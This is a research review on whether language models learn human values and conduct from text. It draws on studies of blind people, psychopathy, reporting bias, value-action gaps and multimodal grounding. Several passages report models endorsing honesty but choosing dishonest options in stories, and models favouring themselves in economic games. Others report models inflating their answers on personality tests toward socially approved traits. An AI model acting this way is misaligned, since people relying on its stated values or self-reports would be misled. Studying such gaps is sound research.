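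People can also know an object's color without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an older experiment in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color to sort the same items into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, although the two groups shared a great deal of knowledge. Language models similarly rated the emotional content of words well but seldom mentioned emotion unprompted. In people, at least, such a gap can arise without post-training. A feature that someone knows only from hearsay may not come to mind, or a blind person may reasonably sort fruit by something more useful than color.

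### Moral judgment in psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, superficial charm and poor impulse control. If moral knowledge depended on feeling for other people, people who score high on these traits should have trouble telling right from wrong.

*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes a task first used with children. By the age of three, children usually think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. Early evidence from a small sample studied by the psychologist James Blair suggested that psychopaths do not reliably make this distinction. Those in his sample tended to treat every transgression as wrong no matter who permitted it.

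This mistake is odd for people who supposedly can't see that anything is wrong. One possible reason is that prisoners want to look good. Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which leaves less room for strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders did, but some narrower traits and IQ did. The researchers concluded only that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do know.

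Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) made the stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a greater benefit. In some the harm is impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In others it is personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, with no significant differences between the groups. They also gave similar answers about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. But in a stress test, only the psychopaths showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

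The study was too small to establish that the groups judge alike. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between groups of 14 and 35 people, the difference must be about

2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 0.89 standard deviations,

which is large. The psychopaths were in fact more willing to cause personal harm for others' benefit in 8 of 11 dilemmas, though not by enough to be significant.

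Pooling studies gives a better estimate. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 people, many of them students or members of the public with varying degrees of psychopathic traits. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, less than a third of the smallest difference Cima and colleagues could reliably detect. Results varied widely between studies. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high.

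An unusual answer to a dilemma may also not be a mistake. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, but a utilitarian would call it correct. Someone who agrees to push the man might care a great deal about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or be quicker to act. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski (2021), in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, use a model that separates these three tendencies. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that some of the traits that make up psychopathy predict opposite decisions. A small average correlation may therefore hide larger differences that partly cancel out.

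Trolley dilemmas may also test the wrong thing. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) points out that they test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning, rather than sensitivity to a victim's distress. When the study asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them, psychopathy did affect people's judgments. This resembles the result for pain, where the patients knew the familiar answers but did worse at judging what someone else was going through.

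### Knowing and not caring

Testing whether psychopaths care about moral norms is harder than testing whether they know them. Cima and colleagues inferred from psychopaths' crimes and flat emotional responses that they don't care. But the other offenders in the study had committed similar crimes, and murder was slightly more common among them (35 percent, against 29 percent of the psychopaths). The standard checklist for psychopathy includes criminal history, callousness and lack of moral emotions, so people selected with it can be expected to be callous, whatever they know about moral norms. It also counts impulsiveness, so some of them may care about a norm and still fail to act on it.

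Asking people what matters to them comes closer to measuring concern. In six studies that Marshall and colleagues analyzed separately, participants rated how relevant different considerations were to their moral judgments. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether someone was harmed (r = −0.26) and whether something was fair (r = −0.17). The link with harm is stronger than the link with unusual judgments, as one would expect if knowledge were mostly intact and concern were not. It is still modest, since psychopathy scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in how much people say harm matters, although a manipulative person may well say that harm matters more to them than it does.

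*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more direct test. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's own standards, it should be related to answers to the first question but not the second. The results suggest that it affects both, so people with these traits may not only share society's standards less but also understand them slightly less well. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that people who scored high on these traits differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. That supports the idea that they know right from wrong but don't care, although Cima and colleagues had also asked "Would you?" and found no difference.

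The popular claim therefore seems roughly right about knowledge but less well supported as an explanation of the behavior. Lack of concern might cause the small gaps in knowledge, since people learn more about what interests them. The near-normal judgments support Millidge's view that culture shapes values more than drives do. But his view also requires that those judgments guide what people do, which a questionnaire about trolley problems can't show.

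### Differences between these people and a language model

People in all three groups give near-normal answers when someone asks them a familiar question in words. They do less well on some cases that people don't talk about, and what they know may not come to mind or move them to act. A language model may not have the same strengths and weaknesses, because some of its differences from these people suggest it would do better and others suggest it would do worse.

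People who can't feel pain and people who can't see each lack only part of ordinary human experience. Those who can't feel pain still know grief and rejection, and brain scans suggest that they draw on such feelings when they see someone hurt. Blind people learn shapes by touch. In Harnad's terms, both groups have many words grounded in experience from which to build the missing ones, while a base model trained only on text has none. Their success may therefore exaggerate what can be learned from language alone. The link between empathy and pain ratings especially weakens the case for treating patients who can't feel pain as evidence that text is enough, because the most empathetic patients presumably got their empathy from something other than descriptions of pain.

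These people also learn language in conversation. If a blind child says that elephants are furry, someone may correct her, and she can ask what elephant skin feels like. Pretraining offers no chance to ask questions, though its text contains many other people's questions and answers.

On the other hand, a model is trained on far more text than any person reads or hears. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words every day would reach about 550 million by the age of 30. K2-Horizon's flagship model trained on more than 20,000 times as much text, even allowing for words that take more than one token. That text includes many mentions of elephants' bare gray skin. Blind people's errors about animals are therefore a poor guide to a model's errors. Text models do learn much of how colors relate to each other.

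Pretraining also penalizes a model for bad predictions about subjects that a person might ignore. A blind person has little use for the color of a flamingo, and a callous person has little reason to think about other people's fear. A base model might therefore understand a victim's fear better than a psychopath does, even if it has no more concern for the victim.

Another reason psychopaths are a poor comparison for a base model is that they still want money, sex and status. These desires give them motives to harm people, and they have no conscience to restrain them. A base model has no innate drives, including selfish ones.

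## Whether text records what people do or only what they say

Someone who keeps a diary probably writes more about quarrels than about brushing their teeth. Pretraining text consists of what people thought worth writing down, so a model could predict it perfectly and still be wrong about what people do. This would also distort the model's picture of people's values, because what people do is some of the best evidence of what they care about.

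Models can also be inconsistent, as when a model endorses honesty in a questionnaire and then chooses a dishonest option in a story. More accurate text wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because people are often inconsistent in the same way and accurate text would show it.

### Reporting bias

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme looked up how often phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times, but "was on time" only 23,997 times.

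Their explanation is that writers leave out what readers already know and focus on what will interest them. Writers rarely mention that a man has two legs, and reports of a forest fire cover the destroyed homes but not the chipmunks. The effect can be very large. In 2006 the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes about a third as often as car crashes. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 0.4 per car crash, although the comparison is loose because the text also covers other years and countries.

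For any two events A and B,

odds of A against B in text = odds in life × (chance that someone reports A / chance that someone reports B).

Mentions of lateness outnumber mentions of punctuality by about 15 to 1. If people are on time nine times out of ten, writers must be about 138 times as likely to mention being late as being on time. If people are on time half the time, writers need only be about 15 times as likely to mention being late. As with the reports of helping when nobody is watching, the counts fit both possibilities, so choosing between them requires other evidence about how people behave or what writers choose to mention.

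No single correction would work, because the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. The counts for murder and lateness make people look worse than they are. But "won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

Gordon and Van Durme also list knowledge that people rarely state because it is innate or was learned before they could talk. One of their examples is that people act for reasons, such as getting food or pleasure and avoiding suffering. This comes close to describing the innate drives. A diarist who writes "skipped lunch, snapped at Tom" leaves the reader to infer that hunger was the reason.

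Text can imply facts that it doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. By the same reasoning, "he did the dishes without being asked" suggests that he usually doesn't do them unless asked.

Large models seem able to use such traces. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", presumably because writers assume readers know that bananas are yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested text-only models on 198 objects that have one typical color. Choosing the color that most often appears next to the object's name gave the right answer 43.9 percent of the time. Google's largest PaLM model got 80.8 percent right after seeing five examples, and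 the smallest got 53.0 percent. The larger PaLM models also agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts. These models may have learned the colors from longer passages that state them outright, which the word counts would miss, but the information would still have come from text.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions used to train models that process both images and text. People are more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to write that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. In one very large set of captions, only about 0.1 percent described where objects were in relation to each other. Models trained on such captions were poor at counting and judging positions, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. Caption writers who were given explicit instructions mentioned number and position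 two to three times as often.

Many kinds of text probably indicate the color of bananas indirectly, but the number of people in a particular photo appears only in its caption, if at all. Everyday conduct likely involves both kinds of fact. Many novels and complaints imply that people get irritable when they are tired, but text may contain no trace of how often a typical father loses his temper in the car.

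### What people say they would do

People's statements about their own conduct are another imperfect guide to what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. About 250 hotels and restaurants served them, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90 percent of those that replied said no.

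The study has well-known flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, and about half the businesses never replied. LaPiere was white, and his presence may have made the couple more welcome. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people. The study still shows how badly answers to a general question can predict what happens in a particular case, but it doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves.

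Intentions usually predict behavior better than that. When the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier reviews in 2002, intentions explained about 28 percent of the variation in behavior (a correlation of about 0.53). Only about half of the people who intended to do something did it. A model that learned about exercise mainly from New Year's resolutions would therefore learn a good deal about what people admire but greatly overestimate how much they exercise.

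### Whose lives get written down

Some people also write far more than others, and a model learns more from them. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. Its summary of Australia's firearm policy presented the policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into an argument for controlling immigration. This was a base model, so later training to be agreeable can't explain these changes. Its summaries of United Nations documents were closer to the originals, perhaps because those documents were worded to suit many countries.

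These examples don't show how often such changes happened, and the model is now very old. But they fit what we would expect from next-token prediction. If Americans wrote most of the online commentary on gun laws, then an American opinion is a likely continuation of a passage about gun laws, even Australia's. The problem affects norms as well as conduct, because the values stated in text are mainly those of people who write a lot.

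### Stated and enacted values in models

Several studies compare models' stated values with their choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) paired 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as work in India and religion in the United States. For each of 56 values in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models then rated how much they agreed with each value in each setting and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

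A model's rating and choice conflicted in between 14 percent of cases (GPT-4o) and 19 percent (GPT-3.5-turbo). Whether that is a lot depends on how often they would conflict by chance. Across the study, about 20 to 30 percent of answers rejected a value. If a share p of both the ratings and the choices reject the value, and the two are unrelated, they conflict with probability

2 × p × (1 − p),

which is 32 to 42 percent here. Most of the models therefore did much better than chance. GPT-3.5-turbo probably didn't, because it often rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues emphasize a stricter score that gives more weight to rejected values. On that score, GPT-4o-mini had 0.67 for settings in the United States but only 0.47 for the Philippines, where guessing would give about 0.3.

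Some of these conflicts may not be real. In one, a model asked about work in India said that it disagreed with "social power", then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for their team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Ordinary managers do all of this as part of their job, whether or not they value power.

Gu, Wang and Han (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025) asked language models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then put the models in specific scenarios. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63 percent of scenarios would score 0.37.

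This measure also counts some reasonable behavior as inconsistent. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the scenarios, a car can save five people by hitting two others. A model that accepts one death to save five could still reject two as too many. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

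*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a separated mother is upset that her son's father is taking the boy to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house without consulting her. Two models wrote responses to each request, each expressing one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. The researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models answered all or some of these questions, along with a standard questionnaire about their values. So did 47 Americans, who each saw about 110 of the questions.

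The models' choices were almost identical. The correlation between how often any two models chose each value was at least 0.99, whereas for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The questionnaire correlated only weakly with the choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

Each of these correlations compares only ten values, so the usual 95 percent interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study therefore can't show that people are more consistent than models, or even that either group is very inconsistent. The similarity between models may also come partly from some options being better advice than others. In the bouncy castle example, one response is to propose a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement, and another is to insist on being consulted about all future plans. The first is better advice, whatever one thinks of power. People's average choices also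 correlated with the models' at 0.99, as one would expect if some values consistently came with better advice.

None of these choices had consequences, so "enacted" is too strong a word for them. Games with payoffs are a little closer to real conduct. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used the estimates to predict the results of economic games. In every game, every model won more for itself than its answers implied. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, Muse and Qwen left their partners with little, although their answers had implied a more even split. This looks like ordinary human hypocrisy, but the models may also have treated the games as contests they were supposed to win.

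### How the question changes the answer

The size of the gap between stated and enacted values depends heavily on what answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which produced two rankings of the same values for each model. When the models had to pick a side every time, the largest Llama 3.1 model's two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and ignored those answers.

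When a model ranks two values about equally, a forced choice between them is mostly noise, and removing such choices leaves the stronger preferences. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models gave so few definite answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A low correlation can therefore mean either that a model contradicts itself or that it has no settled ranking. Including a model's own ranking in its instructions didn't reliably make its choices fit the ranking better, and for the Claude models it made the fit worse.

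Models' stated values are also unreliable when social desirability bias affects their answers. This bias is the tendency to give answers that other people approve of, as when survey respondents say they drink less than they do. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha describe finding the same bias in models that took a standard personality test. After enough questions, the models' answers became more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares this to an average person suddenly being in the 90th percentile for extroversion after five questions. If the researchers told a model that it was taking a personality test, the shift appeared from the start. Shuffling or rewording the questions made no difference.

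Eichstaedt and Salecha suspect that both the training text and post-training contribute to the effect. If the text does, the models have learned something true about human conduct, that people flatter themselves on questionnaires. But Eichstaedt says the effect in models is far larger than any seen in people, so the models seem to exaggerate it.

### Predicting people or an ideal

A direct way to test whether a model knows what people do is to ask it to predict their choices. The model's own choices don't show this. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict 9,831 choices between gambles. Suppose one gamble pays $10 with probability 0.6 and $2 otherwise, and another pays $7 with probability 0.8 and $1 otherwise. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff times its probability, which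 is $6.80 for the first and $5.80 for the second. Someone who wanted to maximize their average winnings would always choose the first, but many people prefer the second, which is safer.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of choosing the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than when it was asked about people.

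In a second task, the models saw what someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.97. When people interpret others' choices, they also assume those choices are rational, even though their own often aren't. The model seems to have learned how people explain each other better than how they behave. This weakens the hope that explanations of motives in novels and advice columns could serve as labels, because those explanations may also assume people are more rational than they are.

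Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that editing is partly responsible, since revision removes errors of reasoning from books and articles. But the step-by-step reasoning also matters, because without it GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated with expected value at 0.41, slightly less than people's choices did. A model that writes out the arithmetic may therefore predict choices as if people did the same, though most don't. All the models they tested had also gone through post-training.

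Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated the two stages of training. They took 120 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version and compared how well each predicted what people did. Their main data were 10,050 decisions in games that last several rounds. In one, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round they fail to agree. After leaving out pairs whose predictions were unusable, they counted which model did better:

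| What people were choosing | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Moves in games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| One of two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in the longer games, the post-trained models did better in the first round. In bargaining, they won the first-round comparisons 61 to 32, but the base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues think post-training pushes predictions towards behavior that people approve of. This helps when people have no history with each other and act roughly as a textbook recommends, but hurts once one player has made an insulting offer and the other wants to retaliate.

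Much of assistants' tendency to idealize people therefore seems to come from post-training. The base models had learned from text that people bluff and bear grudges, even though hardly anyone recommends it. The lottery results are less encouraging for pretraining, because the base models did worse than models that may themselves have been too rational.

A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 post-trained models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it presented it as routine. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers tested, this is because people care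 more about quality and less about price when they are buying a treat. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording showed both a greater weight on quality and a smaller weight on price.

### What Centaur learned from ten million choices

If text lacks information about what people do, training a model on records of their choices should improve its predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, using Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 70B. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain language, including 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then created a model called Centaur by training Llama to predict the choices but not the surrounding instructions.

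They scored both models on data that Centaur had not seen. The score is the same kind of average loss as in pretraining, but computed only on people's choices, so lower is better. The percentages in the table are this score converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

| Test | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.58 (56%) | 0.44 (64%) |
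| A familiar task with a new story | 0.63 (53%) | 0.51 (60%) |
| Three options where similar tasks had two | 0.62 (54%) | 0.42 (66%) |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.92 (15%) | 1.65 (19%) |

So records of choices added something that pretraining on text had not supplied, as we would expect from reporting bias. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, for example by sending spaceships to different planets in search of treasure. People rarely write down each choice of this kind, or that they chose a worse option out of curiosity.

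But the improvement may not mean that the information was missing from the text. Llama may have learned how people explore but failed to detect that the transcript called for that knowledge. Fine-tuning left Llama's 70 billion original parameters unchanged and added about 105 million, or 0.15 percent. That small proportion might suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirected existing knowledge, but 105 million parameters are enough to learn a good deal that is new. The improvement on tasks that were new to Centaur fits either explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining the fine-tuning data carefully before interpreting Centaur's performance, and cautions against treating good predictions as a sign that the model works like a human mind.

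Binz and colleagues also tested models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment, and these averaged 0.56. Without any fine-tuning, Llama did almost as well at 0.58. It had the advantage of being given each person's earlier choices in the experiment, but it had learned from text how to use them.

Most of these experiments have little to do with morality. They show that text leaves out some of how people learn and explore, but they don't measure how much it leaves out about keeping promises or caring for a sick parent. Records of such conduct would be much harder to collect on a similar scale.

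### Gossip, confession and statistics

Defenders of pretraining can reply that people write about conduct all the time, though usually other people's. Besides testimony and anonymous confessions, text contains gossip, former employees' descriptions of the boss, and published figures on how many people donate, cheat or go back to smoking. On this view, text does record what people do, though sparsely, and a large enough model can make up for the gaps.

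The evidence mostly suggests that text records what people do as well as what they say. Llama's predictions of people's choices in laboratory experiments, and the base models' success in games where people retaliate, would be hard to explain if text contained only norms and good intentions. The PaLM models also learned that bananas are yellow, even though the books they learned from more often call them green.

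But text records what people do only when somebody has a reason to write about it. Affairs hurt someone and interest readers, so text probably contains a great deal about how they begin and end. Few people have a reason to write about a parent being patient with a slow child on an ordinary morning, although that patience may reveal more about what the parent values. Statistics fill some of these gaps, but only where a researcher thought to collect them. For example, researchers used a week of parents' logs to show how unequally Danish mothers and fathers share nighttime care.

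Pretraining also does not particularly encourage a model to combine the two kinds of evidence. It helps to know what fathers claim when predicting a forum post in which one says he and his wife split night-time childcare equally, and what fathers actually do when predicting the results of a sleep study. A model can learn both and still give the flattering version when a question is worded more like a forum post than a study.

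Researchers could test how far models go beyond the published figures by observing an everyday behavior nobody has measured before, such as how often people return a shopping cart in the rain, and also asking people how often they do it. They would then prompt a base model separately with the beginning of an observer's log and the beginning of a survey report. If the model had learned only what people say, it would predict similar rates in both, but if it had learned how behavior differs from what people say, it should predict a lower rate in the log, close to the observed rate.

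## Whether images, sound and bodies supply what text lacks

A camera over a supermarket parking lot records every abandoned shopping cart, including those nobody writes about. Images and sound might therefore fill some of the gaps that writers leave. Developers already train many models on pictures as well as text, and some on audio and video. Other developers have put language models in control of robots, and a few researchers want to build machines that can come to harm. These additions may supply very different things. A photograph of a crying child adds evidence about crying, whereas a machine that breaks down unless it maintains itself might have something closer to a drive.

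### Words for smells, movements and inner states

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a word's meaning models share with people. They used two existing sets of human ratings for about 4,442 English words. In one, 829 people rated seven general features, including valence, arousal, size and how easy the thing is to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including interoception, and through movements of five parts of the body. Four models from 2023 then rated the same words. The ChatGPT models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them instead how strongly human beings experience each thing.

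For every combination of a model and a feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other:

| Kind of feature | Cases where the model's agreement was no lower |
|---|---|
| General (non-sensorimotor) | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movements.

Valence and arousal count as general features here. On both, all four models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text, agreed with individual people more than people agreed with each other. This comparison, too, favors models that give typical answers, but text evidently contains plenty of information about how pleasant or exciting a thing is.

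The results for interoception varied much more between models. GPT-4's agreement with people was only 0.11 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, so this was probably one of its four successes on the senses. The gap was 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini. A model could therefore correctly rate dread as unpleasant and agitating but misjudge how much people feel it in their bodies. Training on images didn't reliably help, since Gemini had trained on pictures and video and still did worst.

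Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movements were hardest. People may rarely describe their movements (a reporting bias), or understanding words for movement may depend more on having a body. In support of the second, they mention that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

### What seeing and hearing changed

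To estimate the effect of visual training, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In both pairs, the model trained on images improved most on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. The strength of that correlation explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across features for the GPT models and 26 percent for Google's. The benefit extended to touch, presumably because people can often handle what they can see. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images.

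Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison. GPT-4o is probably similar in size to GPT-4 but can also process audio and video. The table gives the correlations between the models' ratings of words and people's, and between two groups of ten people:

| Sense | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.781 |
| Vision | 0.690 | 0.439 | 0.696 |
| Interoception | 0.660 | 0.725 | 0.707 |

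GPT-4o did no better on hearing and much worse on vision. It did improve on interoception, which neither microphones nor cameras measure. Among the smaller models, GPT-3.5 takes only text and GPT-4o-mini also takes images and audio, but both scored 0.549 on interoception. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of these models, so other differences between them could be masking a benefit from images and audio. Word ratings may also fail to detect such a benefit. A model could learn from recordings how a frightened voice trembles without changing its rating of how strongly the word "scream" evokes hearing.

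Giving a model the missing ratings works much better. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. They compared how far apart words were in the model's ratings and in people's. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's ratings of movement. Gains were smallest for taste and smell, where most words are rated near zero, so the model has little to learn from.

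The transfer from Dutch to English and from the senses to movement suggests that the model already had some of the relevant information but had not been using it. However, a version trained on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format improved much less at giving ratings, so part of the gain may be skill at one kind of task. In either case, numerical human judgments were enough to improve the model without any new sensory input.

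A stricter test is whether a model can infer sensory details that a sentence implies but doesn't state. For example, a sentence about someone hammering a nail into a floor implies that the nail points down. Lee and colleagues describe a study that tested multimodal models on implied shapes, colors and orientations, and they note that few studies have tested multimodal models this way. Across tests of grounding in general, models usually beat chance but did worse than people in most studies that compared the two.

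Models have also had difficulty recognizing bodies. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture of about a dozen dots placed on a person's joints, which people recognize at once as a human figure. Gemini 2.0 mistook it for a constellation. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees still caused errors. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training to fix such failures, and the models they tested are now old. They think a model that recognized the figure would still have no experience of warmth or hunger.

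### Predicting feelings from pictures

People's reactions to photographs show more directly what images can add. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 vision models, most of which had trained only on images and on tasks such as recognizing objects. Their procedure was:

1. They took 900 photographs that hundreds of people had rated for valence, arousal and beauty.
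2. They ran each photograph through a model and recorded the activity in every layer.
3. They fitted a linear formula that turned this activity into people's average rating, using all the photographs but one, and used the formula to predict the rating of the remaining photograph. They repeated this for every photograph.

People don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal model couldn't predict every difference in the ratings. Conwell and colleagues therefore calculated

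share of explainable variance = r² / R²,

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and R measures how well the average rating of one half of the people predicts that of the other half. For valence, the 72 object-recognition models had an average r of 0.663, and R was 0.992, which gives about 45 percent. The average was 51 percent for arousal and 57 percent for beauty. With a second set of images, which people had rated only for beauty, the overall average was 53.5 percent. The best purely visual model reached 72.9 percent. *CLIP*, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, reached 87.0 percent.

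The best vision-only models therefore explain most of people's feelings about images, but the average one does not explain most of the variation in valence, which matters most for values because it concerns whether something is good or bad. For arousal, the average model's predictions were closer to the group's ratings than 78 percent of individual raters were, but for valence they were closer than only 17 percent. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) also found that vision-only models account for most of the explainable variance in ratings of beauty.

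It is unclear how much language contributed to CLIP's lead. CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images, and a caption such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" conveys a feeling as well as describing the scene. Conwell and colleagues compared models trained on the same 15 million images. Learning from captions rather than from images alone raised the score by 4 to 5 percentage points for two model sizes and made no clear difference for a third.

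These results give some support to defenders of pretraining. A thing's appearance contains a great deal of information about how people will feel about it, and a system without a body can extract that information. The models learned to do this from training on images, since every trained object-recognition model outperformed an untrained copy of itself.

But the preference for a kitten over an open wound came from the human ratings to which Conwell and colleagues fitted their formula, not from the purely visual models. If they had reversed the sign of every weight, the formula would have used the same visual features to give high scores to images people find repulsive. Training on images was enough for the models to pick up distinctions that matter to people, but the ratings were needed to show which side of each distinction people prefer. The success of these models also shows that a system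 can predict feelings without having any, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a language model feels something.

Photographs of people were the hardest to predict in the main set, with an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for landscapes. This may be because reactions to people depend on things a photograph doesn't show. For example, a picture of a man carrying a sleeping child can look the same whether he is her father or has just abducted her.

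### Robots that act

A system with a body can find things out by acting, which a model can't do during pretraining. A robot in a care home could bring a resident tea and see whether she drinks it, then bring it without staying to chat and see whether she still asks for it. Over many visits, it could learn whether she wanted the tea or the company. Much of what it learned about this one person's wants would be missing from anything she had written.

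There seems to be little work on whether such training changes how a model represents feelings or values. Kadambi and colleagues reported in October 2025 that tests of embodiment in multimodal models had focused on external skills, such as spatial reasoning and planning movements. For example, Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robotic arms, on tasks it had not practiced. Extra training in physical reasoning doubled its success on these tasks, but the evaluations did not measure anything like feeling.

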